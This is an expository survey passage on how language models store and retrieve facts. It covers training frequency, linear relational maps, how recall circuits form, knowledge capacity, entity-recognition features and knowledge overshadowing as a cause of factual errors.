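The weights of the Gemma 3 models are open, so researchers could apply both classifications to the same errors. They could start with facts that Gemma 3 27B completes correctly in a paragraph but gets wrong in direct questions, and use a trained probe to check whether the correct object can be read from the hidden state at the subject's last token. If it can, the error is probably an extraction failure. If it can't, they could copy the subject's hidden state from the paragraph into the question. If this restores the correct answer, but copying a state from an unrelated paragraph doesn't, the model had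 stored the fact but failed to enrich the subject when it read the question.

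## How does the number of exposures shape the way a fact is stored and retrieved?

More exposures improve both storage and retrieval, but apparently in different ways. In models trained on facts about invented people, the attention patterns that retrieve facts form once and then work for everyone, so recall of a rarely mentioned person depends mainly on how much the model has stored about them. The variety of contexts also matters, because a model that has seen a fact in only one wording can store it and still be unable to answer a question about it. Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is consistent with these findings, but it is correlational and mostly describes averages over many facts.

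### One linear map for a whole relation

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared training counts with how uniformly a model handles all the facts of one relation. They measured this uniformity with the linear relational embedding (LRE), which Hernandez and colleagues had applied to language models in 2024. An LRE replaces everything the network does between the subject's name and the answer with one matrix and a constant.

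Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should complete with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let $o$ be the final hidden state at "the". If $F(s,c)$ is the computation that turns $s$ into $o$, and $c$ is the rest of the prompt, the LRE approximates it as

$$F(s,c) \approx Ws + b$$

$$W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[F(s,c) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\,s\right]$$

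The derivative measures how much each number in $o$ changes after a small change to each number in $s$. The researchers compute the averages over eight examples of the relation, such as eight musicians. They also multiply $W$ by a constant for each relation, because the averaged slopes are too shallow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden states have only two entries and that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

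Suppose the output layer scores "trumpet" by adding the two entries of the map's output, and "guitar" by doubling the first entry and subtracting the second. If the state for Miles Davis is (3, 1), the map gives (3, 3), so "trumpet" scores 6 and "guitar" scores 3. If the state for Cat Stevens is (0, 2), the same map gives (5, 0), so "trumpet" scores 5 and "guitar" scores 10.

Two scores measure how good such a map is. Faithfulness is how often the map and the full network give the same object, whether or not it is correct. Causality is how often an edit based on the map can change the network's answer to another object in the relation. To make the toy model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the output must move from (3, 3) to (5, 0). Solving backwards through $W$ gives a change of (−3, 1) to the Miles Davis state. The researchers make this kind of edit in the real network, run the remaining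 layers, and check whether the answer changes as intended. They rely mainly on causality, because faithfulness can be high for a half-trained model that gives every subject the same answer.

A high causality score suggests that the subjects' states contain their objects in a similar format, which later layers read in a similar way. In the recall circuit, enrichment and extraction would then both work much the same way for every subject in the relation. A low score doesn't show whether enrichment or extraction varies.

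### Frequency thresholds and the constellation exception

Merullo and colleagues started with 25 factual relations, such as countries and their capitals or people and their mothers, but left out one, the continents of landmarks, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. The relations contain about 10,500 different subjects and objects. They fitted LREs to GPT-J and to two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested OLMo at eight points in training, from 41 billion to about 2 trillion tokens.

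For OLMo, they reconstructed the training batches and counted how often a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence. This gave them a separate count for every checkpoint and excluded pairs that appeared in the same long document but were split into different sequences for training. For GPT-J, whose exact batches weren't available, they counted the documents in the Pile that contained both.

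In the OLMo models, the correlation between a relation's causality and its average subject-object co-occurrence count was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject counts and 0.59 for object counts. Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that how often two entities appeared together mattered more for accuracy than how often either one appeared.

Causality was consistently high, with a mean above 0.9, once the average number of co-occurrences passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations that had already passed this threshold after 41 billion training tokens usually had high causality by then, so a long training run isn't necessary if the facts appear often enough early on. The difference between the two OLMo models suggests that larger models need fewer exposures, although Merullo and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from three models.

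Relations below the threshold can also have a good linear map, and a model can answer questions correctly without one. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data, yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five example facts. Random guessing can't explain this accuracy, because there are 88 recognised constellations. Causality for this relation was only 44%.

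We don't know how OLMo-7B recalls which constellation a star belongs to. It may store the link for each star differently, so that no single matrix works for all of them. Or the layer the researchers used for this relation may come too early, before the network has added the constellation to the star's state, although they did search for the best layer. In either case, the lack of a linear map doesn't mean that the model lacks the facts. Only one other relation, between products and the companies that make them, had much higher accuracy than causality, and its counts were also low.

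Elsewhere, accuracy and causality were hard to separate. In the fully trained OLMo-7B, they differed by an average of 11 percentage points or less, so it is difficult to say whether exposure produces linear structure in particular or just produces knowledge, which then tends to be linear.

For a few relations, causality rose before accuracy. At one point in training, causality for the relation between countries and their typical foods was 65%, while accuracy was 42%. Causality can exceed accuracy because an edit may succeed even if the model's original answer was wrong. LREs fitted only to examples the model got wrong worked about as well as those fitted to examples it got right. Both results suggest that a model can have a working readout for a relation before it has stored the right object for each subject.

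### What an average count can't show

The thresholds apply to the average across a relation's facts, so they don't mean that a model needs 1,000 exposures to learn a fact. If one pair in a relation with 100 facts appears 91,000 times and each of the other 99 appears 91 times, the average is about 1,000. A relation can therefore pass the threshold because of a few famous facts, and the resulting map may still work for obscure ones.

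Another experiment comes closer to individual facts. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to predict training counts from LRE scores and the model's answer probabilities. They fitted it on one model and tested it on the other. This is how often a prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count:

| What the regression predicted | Using LRE scores | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
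| Object count in GPT-J's data | 65% | 31% |
| Object count in OLMo's data | 49% | 41% |
| Subject–object count in GPT-J's data | 76% | 57% |
| Subject–object count in OLMo's data | 68% | 67% |

The scores contain information about frequency, but for single pairs in OLMo they predicted it hardly better than the average did. Some predictions also changed greatly with the subject. The regression estimated that "Princess Diana" appeared about 5,800 times when the prompt was about Prince William's mother, but only 131 times when it was about Prince Harry's. The true count was 27,094. Exposure is therefore much less closely related to linear structure for individual facts than it is across relations.

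The researchers didn't change any of the counts, and they say they can't make causal claims because retraining the models on altered data would cost too much. Relations with frequent pairs also differ from the rest in other ways. Many concern countries, for example, which appear in many other contexts. Researchers have to control the training text to isolate the effect of exposure.

### How the recall circuit forms during training

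In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Every time a person came up, a program wrote a new biography using 20 sentence templates per attribute. The researchers kept another five for testing, so a model couldn't succeed on the test sentences by memorising the wording. Most experiments used an 8-layer model with 44 million parameters.

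Learning had three phases. The model quickly learned which values are common in general, for instance that a sentence about a birthplace ends with a city. Its performance then stayed at the best level possible for a model that knows nothing about any individual. It started to learn which person was born in which city only after this plateau.

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Each training step covers a fixed number of biographies, so doubling the population halves how often each person appears. A plateau that lasts twice as long therefore ends after roughly the same number of exposures per person.

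To find out what changes during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at several stages of training, then trained a new model from scratch using one of these saved sets in place of its own patterns. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than an untrained network's because they focused attention on the words for the attribute and put too little on the name.

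The researchers suggest that the model learns slowly until its attention links the answer to the name. When the model predicts the wrong city, training has to adjust the parameters that process the person's name. If the position of the prediction doesn't attend to the name, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words. Attention from that position to the name increased throughout the plateau, which fits this account but is only correlational. The experiment with saved patterns is an intervention, and it supports the same account.

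They then made some people more common than others by choosing the person at rank $i$ with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ makes everyone equally likely, while with $\alpha = 0.7$ the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the person at rank 1,000. The plateau was shortest for values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. Larger values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

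After the plateau, an uneven distribution has the opposite effect and slows learning. The researchers argue that this happens because the model is still learning about the rarest people long after it has learned the common ones. The most effective schedule they tried trained on a subset of the population first, then on everyone equally. The gain was large when the population was large. This is good evidence that attention patterns learned from a few people also work for the rest.

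If natural pretraining works the same way, famous entities help a model learn to retrieve facts about obscure ones. Rarity would then mainly weaken storage, except early in training, when the model can't yet retrieve anyone's facts. However, Zucchet and colleagues measured attention over the whole population and didn't compare the same model's internal states for rare and common people, which would be a more direct test.

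Consistent with this division, the models started giving overconfident wrong answers about people they had never seen as soon as they learned facts about people in the training set. They were less confident in these answers than in those about familiar people. The retrieval patterns evidently operate on any name, even one for which the network has nothing stored. The experiment reproduces in a controlled setting the kind of error seen in the case of Adam Kalai's birthday.

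The other result comes from training a finished model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it had learned about the original people, while its attention patterns hardly changed. A small network with one hidden layer and no attention showed similar losses on a toy memory task. Both findings suggest that the damage is to the stored associations. Mixing the original biographies back in helped only partly. Extra training only on people the model had already been trained on caused no such damage, so the damage seems to come from storing new associations in the same weights.

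### Rare people in an existing model

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of frequency in models already trained on ordinary text. The researchers continued training GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on text about fictional people, most of whom appeared only a few times, and compared people mentioned once, two to five times, and six to 27 times. The models trained on the text repeatedly, so they saw even the rarest people more than once.

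At each stage, Ou and colleagues extracted a circuit for each frequency group. They treated the network as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They estimated how much each edge contributes to the right answer by comparing the network's activity on the original prompt and an altered one. They kept the 8,000 to 50,000 highest-scoring edges, enough to retain over 70% of the model's performance. They then ran this circuit alone on other facts from the same group and checked whether the answer's first token was among its top ten predictions.

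Circuits for frequently mentioned people performed better. This could mean that rare facts have a worse circuit or that the circuit has less information to work with. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers tested circuits from one frequency group on facts from another. They conclude that the poor results for rare people probably come from "insufficient knowledge representations" and not from a limit on what the circuits can do, which suggests that the problem is storage. Their caution is justified because estimates of which edges matter are probably least reliable for facts that the model has barely learned.

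The circuits also changed in two phases. Ou and colleagues tracked how concentrated the importance was, using the entropy

$$H(\mathcal{C}) = -\sum_{e} P(e)\log P(e)$$

where $P(e)$ is the share of the total importance that belongs to edge $e$. If four edges matter equally, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of them has 97% of the importance and the others have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits.

Entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with the turning point after one to seven passes through the text, depending on the model. The researchers interpret the first phase as the circuit forming and the second as the same circuit becoming more efficient. In the smallest GPT-2, they imposed layouts from different stages on the model throughout training. Final performance was 54% better on average with layouts from after the turning point than with earlier ones.

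The middle and deep layers learned extraction before the lower layers learned to enrich the subjects. In Zucchet and colleagues' models, attention also became useful before the MLPs had stored much about individuals. If learning usually follows this order, a model that has seen a fact too few times would tend to have working extraction but poor enrichment for that fact. That would fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that the subject contributes little to most wrong answers about obscure entities.

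Ou and colleagues also found that the models learned new facts more easily when they had already learned about the entity than when it was completely new. How easily a model learns a fact about a person therefore depends on more than how often that person appears in the new text. An obscure fact about a famous person may be easier to store than an equally rare fact about someone new to the model.

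### How many bits a hundred exposures leave behind

Researchers can also measure storage in bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers with up to about 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 20 million invented people. They calculated how much information the trained network must contain to predict the people's attributes as well as it does.

If a person could have attended any of 300 universities, the fact of which one they attended contains $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2 bits. A model that gives every university the same probability has stored none of those bits. If a model gives the correct university a probability of 1/4, it has stored $\log_2(300 \times \tfrac{1}{4})$, or about 6.2 bits. Another university could still have a higher probability, so a model can store most of a fact and still answer the question incorrectly.

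The total for a model with $P$ parameters, divided by its size, is its capacity ratio:

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

$N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names, and $S_0$ the number of possible attribute combinations. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how badly the model predicts names and attributes. Each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits of information.

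When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth or width. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store facts about roughly 3.8 million people after 1,000 exposures each, and 1.9 million after 100.

The architecture made little difference at 1,000 exposures but more at 100. These are approximate capacities in bits per parameter, some of them calculated from the ratios that Allen-Zhu and Li report:

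| Training condition | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 2 | 1 |
| LLaMA design | 2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-2 design without MLPs | 2 | below 0.7 |
| GPT-2 design, with seven times as much junk text | 0.8 | 0.05 |

Models without MLPs eventually stored as much as the others, so attention can also store facts. MLPs seem to matter more when exposures are limited. This could partly explain why they are prominent in the recall circuit, since many facts in a real corpus appear far fewer than 1,000 times. The figure for LLaMA is lower because it uses gated MLPs, which are harder to train. Two models trained on the same corpus could therefore differ in how well they store moderately rare facts, even if they store frequent facts equally well.

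The condition with junk text most resembles a real corpus. In the other conditions, every fact in the training data appeared equally often, so "100 exposures" describes a short training run in which all facts are rare. In a web corpus, rare facts compete with much other text for the same parameters. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, the capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell to a twentieth of its original value. Adding a marker to the start of every useful text, much like a website's name, restored it to half. A rare fact may therefore be more likely to be learned if it appears in a source that the model can recognise as informative.

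These experiments measure only how much the network stores in total. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't trace where it stores the facts, and they tested only a few exposure levels. Their figure of 1,000 exposures counts explicit statements of each fact, whereas the 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B are the average number of times that two names appear in the same sequence.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. If so, such a model is large enough to hold many long-tail facts. But the estimate assumes that each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and long-tail facts by definition appear less often.

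### The same fact in too few contexts

In one version of the dataset, each person had a single biography with fixed wording, which the models saw 1,000 times. They stored almost as many bits per parameter as before. However, earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li showed that models trained on such fixed text can answer almost no questions about it, even after further training on questions about other people. Repetition can therefore store a fact without making it retrievable. This matters for long-tail facts because a fact that few documents state usually appears in few wordings.

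*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) tested the effect of context separately, on a much smaller scale. Each training sequence contains 50 tokens and no real language. A source token in the first half and its target in the second act like a subject and an object, and the filler around them comes from one of ten templates. Templates can differ in the statistical pattern of the filler, the positions of the two fact tokens, or both.

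The researchers used 100 facts and varied the number of templates each appeared in, from one to nine. They tested a 4-layer transformer on facts in familiar templates and in templates where those facts had never appeared. In familiar templates, recall eventually became perfect at every level of diversity, although it usually took longer when a fact had appeared in more templates.

How well a model recalled facts in new templates depended on how the templates differed. With some types of variation, a model that had seen each fact in very few templates never learned to recall it in new ones, however long it trained. Models trained on more diverse templates learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. When training time was short, an intermediate number of templates worked best, so spreading a few exposures over as many contexts as possible isn't always the best strategy.

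A model that recalls a fact only in its familiar template has what Calderon and colleagues would call a recall failure. To find the components responsible, Behnia and colleagues took parts from a model trained on diverse data, put them into a new model, and trained the remaining parts on low-diversity data. They found that the embedding layer, which supplies the initial token vectors, and the output layer were jointly responsible. Replacing only one of them didn't restore recall, but replacing both helped, and the attention and MLP layers could then learn a general solution even from uniform contexts.

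This places the bottleneck outside the middle layers that studies of recall circuits emphasise. The result may not transfer to large models, because each source in this experiment has its own token, so the embedding layer can learn something specific about it. Obscure real names usually share their tokens with other names. The experiment also varied diversity while keeping the number of training sequences fixed, so it shows the effect of having few contexts rather than few exposures.

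### Updating facts about less frequent entities

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and two LLaMA models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on revised versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages. After each pass, they asked the models ten questions about each of 100 people and places. Half of these entities were very frequent in OLMo's original training corpus, and half were less frequent.

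They report that frequency was the strongest predictor of learning, and that models learned little or nothing about the less frequent entities. But the average scores in their own tables don't support so large a difference. Each score is the percentage of the words in the correct answers that also appeared in the model's replies:

| Model | Entities | Before training | Best result after training | With the correct page supplied |
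|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | High frequency | 49 | 56 | 64 |
| | Low frequency | 33 | 42 | 61 |
| LLaMA 8B | High frequency | 60 | 63 | 67 |
| | Low frequency | 44 | 47 | 70 |
| LLaMA 1B | High frequency | 38 | 50 | 62 |
| | Low frequency | 22 | 33 | 58 |

The two groups improved by almost the same amount, from 33% to 42% for the less frequent entities and from 49% to 56% for the frequent ones. The apparent difference probably comes from how Mousavi and colleagues defined learning. They counted an entity as learned when its score reached 60%, and the less frequent entities started about 16 points further from that mark, so they could improve slightly more and still not count as learned.

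The less frequent entities also aren't rare. Each appears in at least 1,000 documents, and the list includes Rafael Nadal, Theresa May and Ed Sheeran. When the models were given the correct page, the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared or reversed, so the questions about less frequent entities weren't much harder to answer from text.

The scores were unstable during training. In OLMo, the most common training method raised the average score from 41% to 45% and then lowered it to 35%, even as the model's predictions of the training text kept improving. The researchers then extracted circuits from the smaller LLaMA model and found that, after the first pass, other edges had replaced most of those in the original circuit. They think this contributed to the forgetting, since the model kept changing the circuit it used to recall the facts instead of strengthening one.

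The circuits came only from prompts about the heads of state of 16 frequently mentioned countries, such as France and Japan, so they can't show whether less frequent entities have weaker storage, weaker retrieval or both. The training method also limits the conclusions, because it updated only the attention heads' query and value matrices and the models had to learn the new facts without any change to their MLPs.

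## Why do models also get facts wrong about well-known entities?

Some facts about famous people are obscure, and a model that recognises the name may invent an answer instead of declining. It may also give a wrong answer that appears with the subject more often in the training data than the right one does. When a question compares two entities, smaller models in particular often choose by fame or word order, even when they can give the correct figures for both. Relative counts predict some of these errors, but most evidence about what happens inside the network comes from other questions, for which researchers didn't count documents.

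### Three counts for one question

Take the question of whom Dante married. One count is the number of documents that mention Dante, another is the number that mention him together with his wife, Gemma Donati. A third is the number that mention him with a rival, which is a wrong answer of the right type. The obvious rival is Beatrice, the woman he wrote about. In this table, the counts and the minor poet are invented:

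| Question | Subject | Subject and right object | Subject and main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Dante born? | 100,000 | 30,000 (Florence) | 8,000 (Ravenna) |
| Whom did Dante marry? | 100,000 | 300 (Gemma Donati) | 20,000 (Beatrice) |
| Whom did a minor poet marry? | 400 | 300 (his wife) | 5 (a patron) |

Popularity measures only the first count, so it predicts that a model will do equally well on both questions about Dante. The co-occurrence count predicts a difference between those two questions, but not between the questions about the two marriages. Yet the poet's wife appears in three-quarters of the documents about him, while Dante's wife appears in 0.3% of the documents about Dante, and Beatrice appears with Dante 67 times as often as his wife does.

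*Popular but Wrong* (2025) provides evidence that this difference matters. It divides the co-occurrence count $C(s,o)$ by the subject's own count $C(s)$ to give what it calls relation specificity:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{C(s,o)}{C(s)}$$

Among questions with similar co-occurrence counts, models were more accurate when specificity was higher. By this measure, a question about the minor poet's marriage should be easier than one about Dante's. The co-occurrence count was still the best single predictor for questions about films and songs, with partial correlations of up to 0.39. It wasn't the best predictor for basketball players' birthplaces in Llama-3-8B or Qwen2-7B, probably because players and birthplaces appeared together too rarely for these models to learn much.

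Low specificity means most documents about the subject concern something else, but those documents may contain one strong rival, many weak ones or none. The third count is needed to tell these cases apart.

### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside models for a signal that they recognise a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

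They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Ideally, each direction $d_j$ represents one property, and $a_j(x)$ measures how strongly that property is present. Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any given state. For each direction, the researchers took the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown entities on which it was active.

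A few directions separated known from unknown entities well for all four entity types, and the best were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction is active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity directions were also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, so they don't respond only to misspellings and altered titles.

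Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the models use these directions by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state (steering). They asked the chat version of each model 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some of the questions. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer a question about.

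The additions were large, about twice the length of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment therefore shows that the directions can control refusal, but it's less clear how much they control it at their normal strength.

The same directions also affect the recall circuit. Two attention heads that extract attributes, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to a name even when the model knew the entity, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found earlier that weak attention to the subject is associated with wrong answers. Together, these results suggest that one cause of the errors is that a recognition signal at the name partly determines how much the later heads attend to it.

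Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines such questions by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he didn't write. The paper suggests that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. In Gemma 2 2B, the signal for an unknown name seems to matter more, since removing it changed the refusal rate much more than adding the signal for a known name did.

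### Why a familiar name with a rare fact is risky

In both accounts, the recognition signal depends largely on the entity, not on the fact being asked about. This is usually harmless, because the model declines when the name is obscure and answers correctly when both the name and the fact are common. Errors are more likely when the name is common but the fact is rare, since the signal favours answering even though the network may have learned little about that fact. Attention to the name will be strong, so the heads may also pick up other things the model associates with that person.

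The dates that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai's birthday may be an example. He has published widely, so the model has probably seen his name many times and his date of birth hardly ever. But Kalai and colleagues didn't look inside the model, so we can't be sure that the familiar name caused the wrong answers.

Models also have some information about whether they will answer a particular question correctly. Ferrando and colleagues took only questions that an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had answered rather than declined, and looked for directions whose activity just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best direction separated the two only weakly, with a score of 0.73, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. It is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

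None of this shows that subject frequency predicts invented answers. Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by the model's own answers, not by counting training documents, and they didn't separately test known entities on attributes the model had got wrong. Researchers could test the link directly in a model with an open corpus. They could choose facts with the same low co-occurrence count but very different subject counts, and record both the recognition signal and the answer. If the account is right, the model should invent answers more often and decline to answer less often as the subject becomes more common, and weakening the signal should reverse this.

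### When a rival appears more often

A model may also get a fact about a familiar subject wrong because it associates the subject more strongly with something else. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted rivals directly. They tested GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models on facts from 41 relations and counted documents in the Pile, on which all four had trained. These are some of GPT-J's errors, with the number of documents in which each object appears with the subject:

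| Prompt | Right object | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| *La Promesse* was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

The Bell Labs error is the most useful example here because the correct fact isn't rare. Nearly 2,000 documents contain both names, but about three times as many contain Bell Labs and Google. The count for Tim Mitchell is less reliable because Kang and Choi matched words without linking them to entities, so the documents may concern several people of that name.

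They also tested how far counts alone would go. For each subject, they chose the object that shared the most documents with it, from among the objects that occur in that relation. This was right about 60% of the time, as good as GPT-J choosing from the same list. Equal scores don't mean that the two methods fail on the same facts, however, so Kang and Choi looked at GPT-J's errors separately. They grouped these by the probability of finding the right object in a document that mentions the subject. Here are some of the groups:

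| Average probability of the right object | Average probability of GPT-J's answer | Errors in which GPT-J's answer was more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 0.18 | 0.31 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 78% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 95% |
| All errors: 0.46 | 0.35 | 38% |

Part of the rise from 15% to 95% is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence for rivals than it looks. If the right object hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any plausible wrong answer will appear with the subject more often. Kang and Choi don't report how often this would be true of a randomly chosen wrong object. The second column is more informative. Even when the right object was very rare, GPT-J's answer had an average probability of about a quarter, so the model tended to produce words that appear with the subject fairly often.

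The bottom row is less favourable to the theory. In 62% of all errors, GPT-J's answer was no more frequent than the right answer, and on average the right answer was more frequent. Competition from a more frequent wrong answer therefore can't explain most of this model's mistakes, at least when frequency is measured by document counts.

After Kang and Choi fine-tuned the models on 70% of the facts, the models still did worse on the facts from that set that were rare in the Pile. Leaving the most frequent facts out of fine-tuning helped GPT-J memorise rare facts in the training set, but it hurt performance on frequent ones and had almost no effect on facts the model hadn't been fine-tuned on.

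These results don't fully show whether errors come from a weak right answer or a strong rival, because a fact with a low probability usually has both. An experiment could separate the two by holding the number of documents with the right object constant while varying the rival's count. Kang and Choi also looked only at outputs. A strong rival would naturally explain the extraction failures that Yu and colleagues found in GPT-J, but they didn't count documents, so it's unclear whether the wrong answer GPT-J gave had a higher count than the right one.

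### The law of knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tried to predict how often a common association will displace a rarer one. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may answer "Kim Jong Un", as if the question hadn't specified a singer, because "North Korea" overshadows "singer". In the Eric Clapton example from Tong and colleagues, a strong association also overrode a clue.

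The researchers consider two sets of training statements that share most of their words. The common set has $m$ statements with the answer $Y_a$, and the rare set has $n$ statements with the answer $Y_b$. They measure overshadowing by the relative hallucination rate

$$R = \frac{p(Y_a \mid \text{rare prompt})}{p(Y_a \mid \text{common prompt})}$$

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common prompts, where it is right, and to 45% of the rare ones, where it is wrong, $R$ is 0.5. The law relates $R$ to the ratio of the two sets, $P = m/n$:

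$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. With the invented values $\alpha = 0.3$ and $P_c = 1$, and logarithms to base 10, the rate is 0.3 when common statements outnumber rare ones ten to one and 0.6 at a hundred to one, so each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 0.3. The law can't hold for every ratio, because it gives negative rates below $P_c$ and rates above 1 at large enough ratios. The experiments covered ratios from 2 to 100.

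The law also has the same form for relative length and model size. Relative length is the number of tokens in the prompt divided by the number that distinguish the rare case. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes it, so the ratio is 7 to 1. Surprisingly, larger models overshadowed more.

Zhang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding that larger models answer more factual questions correctly. But they trained on at most about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, so their larger models probably had more capacity than they needed. In a real corpus, a larger model can store more of the rare facts, which may outweigh any greater tendency to generalise from common ones.

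The researchers fitted the law to models trained on random tokens, then used it to predict overshadowing in models fine-tuned on English sentences about invented events. The predictions were accurate for a law carried over from meaningless text, differing from the observed rates by 8.0% on average. If the true rate were 50%, the law would typically predict about 46% or 54%.

But $P$ sometimes counts a rival's appearances with other subjects. In one of the tasks, the training data contain five different events with the location "Dubai" and one with "Istanbul", and the model learns to answer "Dubai" whatever the event. Dubai is a common answer to that type of question, but it has no special link to the event in Istanbul. This is closer to the prompt bias that Saynova and colleagues describe than to the case of Bell Labs and Google. The law shows that relative frequency can cause errors even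 when every training statement is true, but researchers still need to test it on rivals of a single well-known subject.

The evidence from natural pretraining is limited. Zhang and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model five questions and counted mentions of the competing conditions in its training data. When they asked for outstanding male nurses, the model included a woman in its list. The training data had 112,177 mentions of female nurses and 5,124 of male nurses. Five examples can't show how often such errors occur or whether they become more common as the ratio of mentions rises.

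### Testing for an ignored word

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a simple test for overshadowing. If removing a word from the prompt hardly changes the model's predictions, the model was probably ignoring that word. For example, when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a chat model named Yoshua Bengio, who isn't African. If the model gives him a similar probability when "African" is removed from the question, the word had little effect on the answer.

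Zhang and colleagues turned this test into a correction. Let $X$ be the full prompt and $X'$ the prompt with the ignored word masked. For words that are likely after both prompts, the corrected score is

$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

which favours answers that the masked word makes more likely. On questions about the times of events, which the researchers designed to cause overshadowing, the correction raised the accuracy of a Llama-2 chat model from 41.4% to 65.0%. The full prompt must therefore have given the right answers some support that ordinary decoding didn't use.

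On ordinary questions, the correction raised accuracy only slightly, from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA and from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions. The researchers report these figures to show that the method does no harm, but the figures also suggest that either this kind of overshadowing causes few everyday factual errors or the correction can't repair most of them. The researchers didn't examine hidden states, so it's unclear whether the ignored word never affects the subject's representation or does affect it but is later outweighed by a stronger signal.

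### Association without the fact

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, come closer to connecting the form of the training text with particular layers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 and Gemma models on facts about invented places, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. One version of the training text stated each fact directly, using ten sentence templates. In the other, each passage listed the colours of several cities and then gave the colour of the country's capital. A reader could work out the capital by matching the colours, but within a passage the wrong cities appeared with the country just as often as the right one.

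Two ratios show what the models learned. Let $h$ be Andoria, $r$ the relation and $t$ Copperton, and let $t'$ be another city:

$$\text{comparison} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t' \mid r, h)} \qquad\qquad \text{negation} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t \mid \neg r, h)}$$

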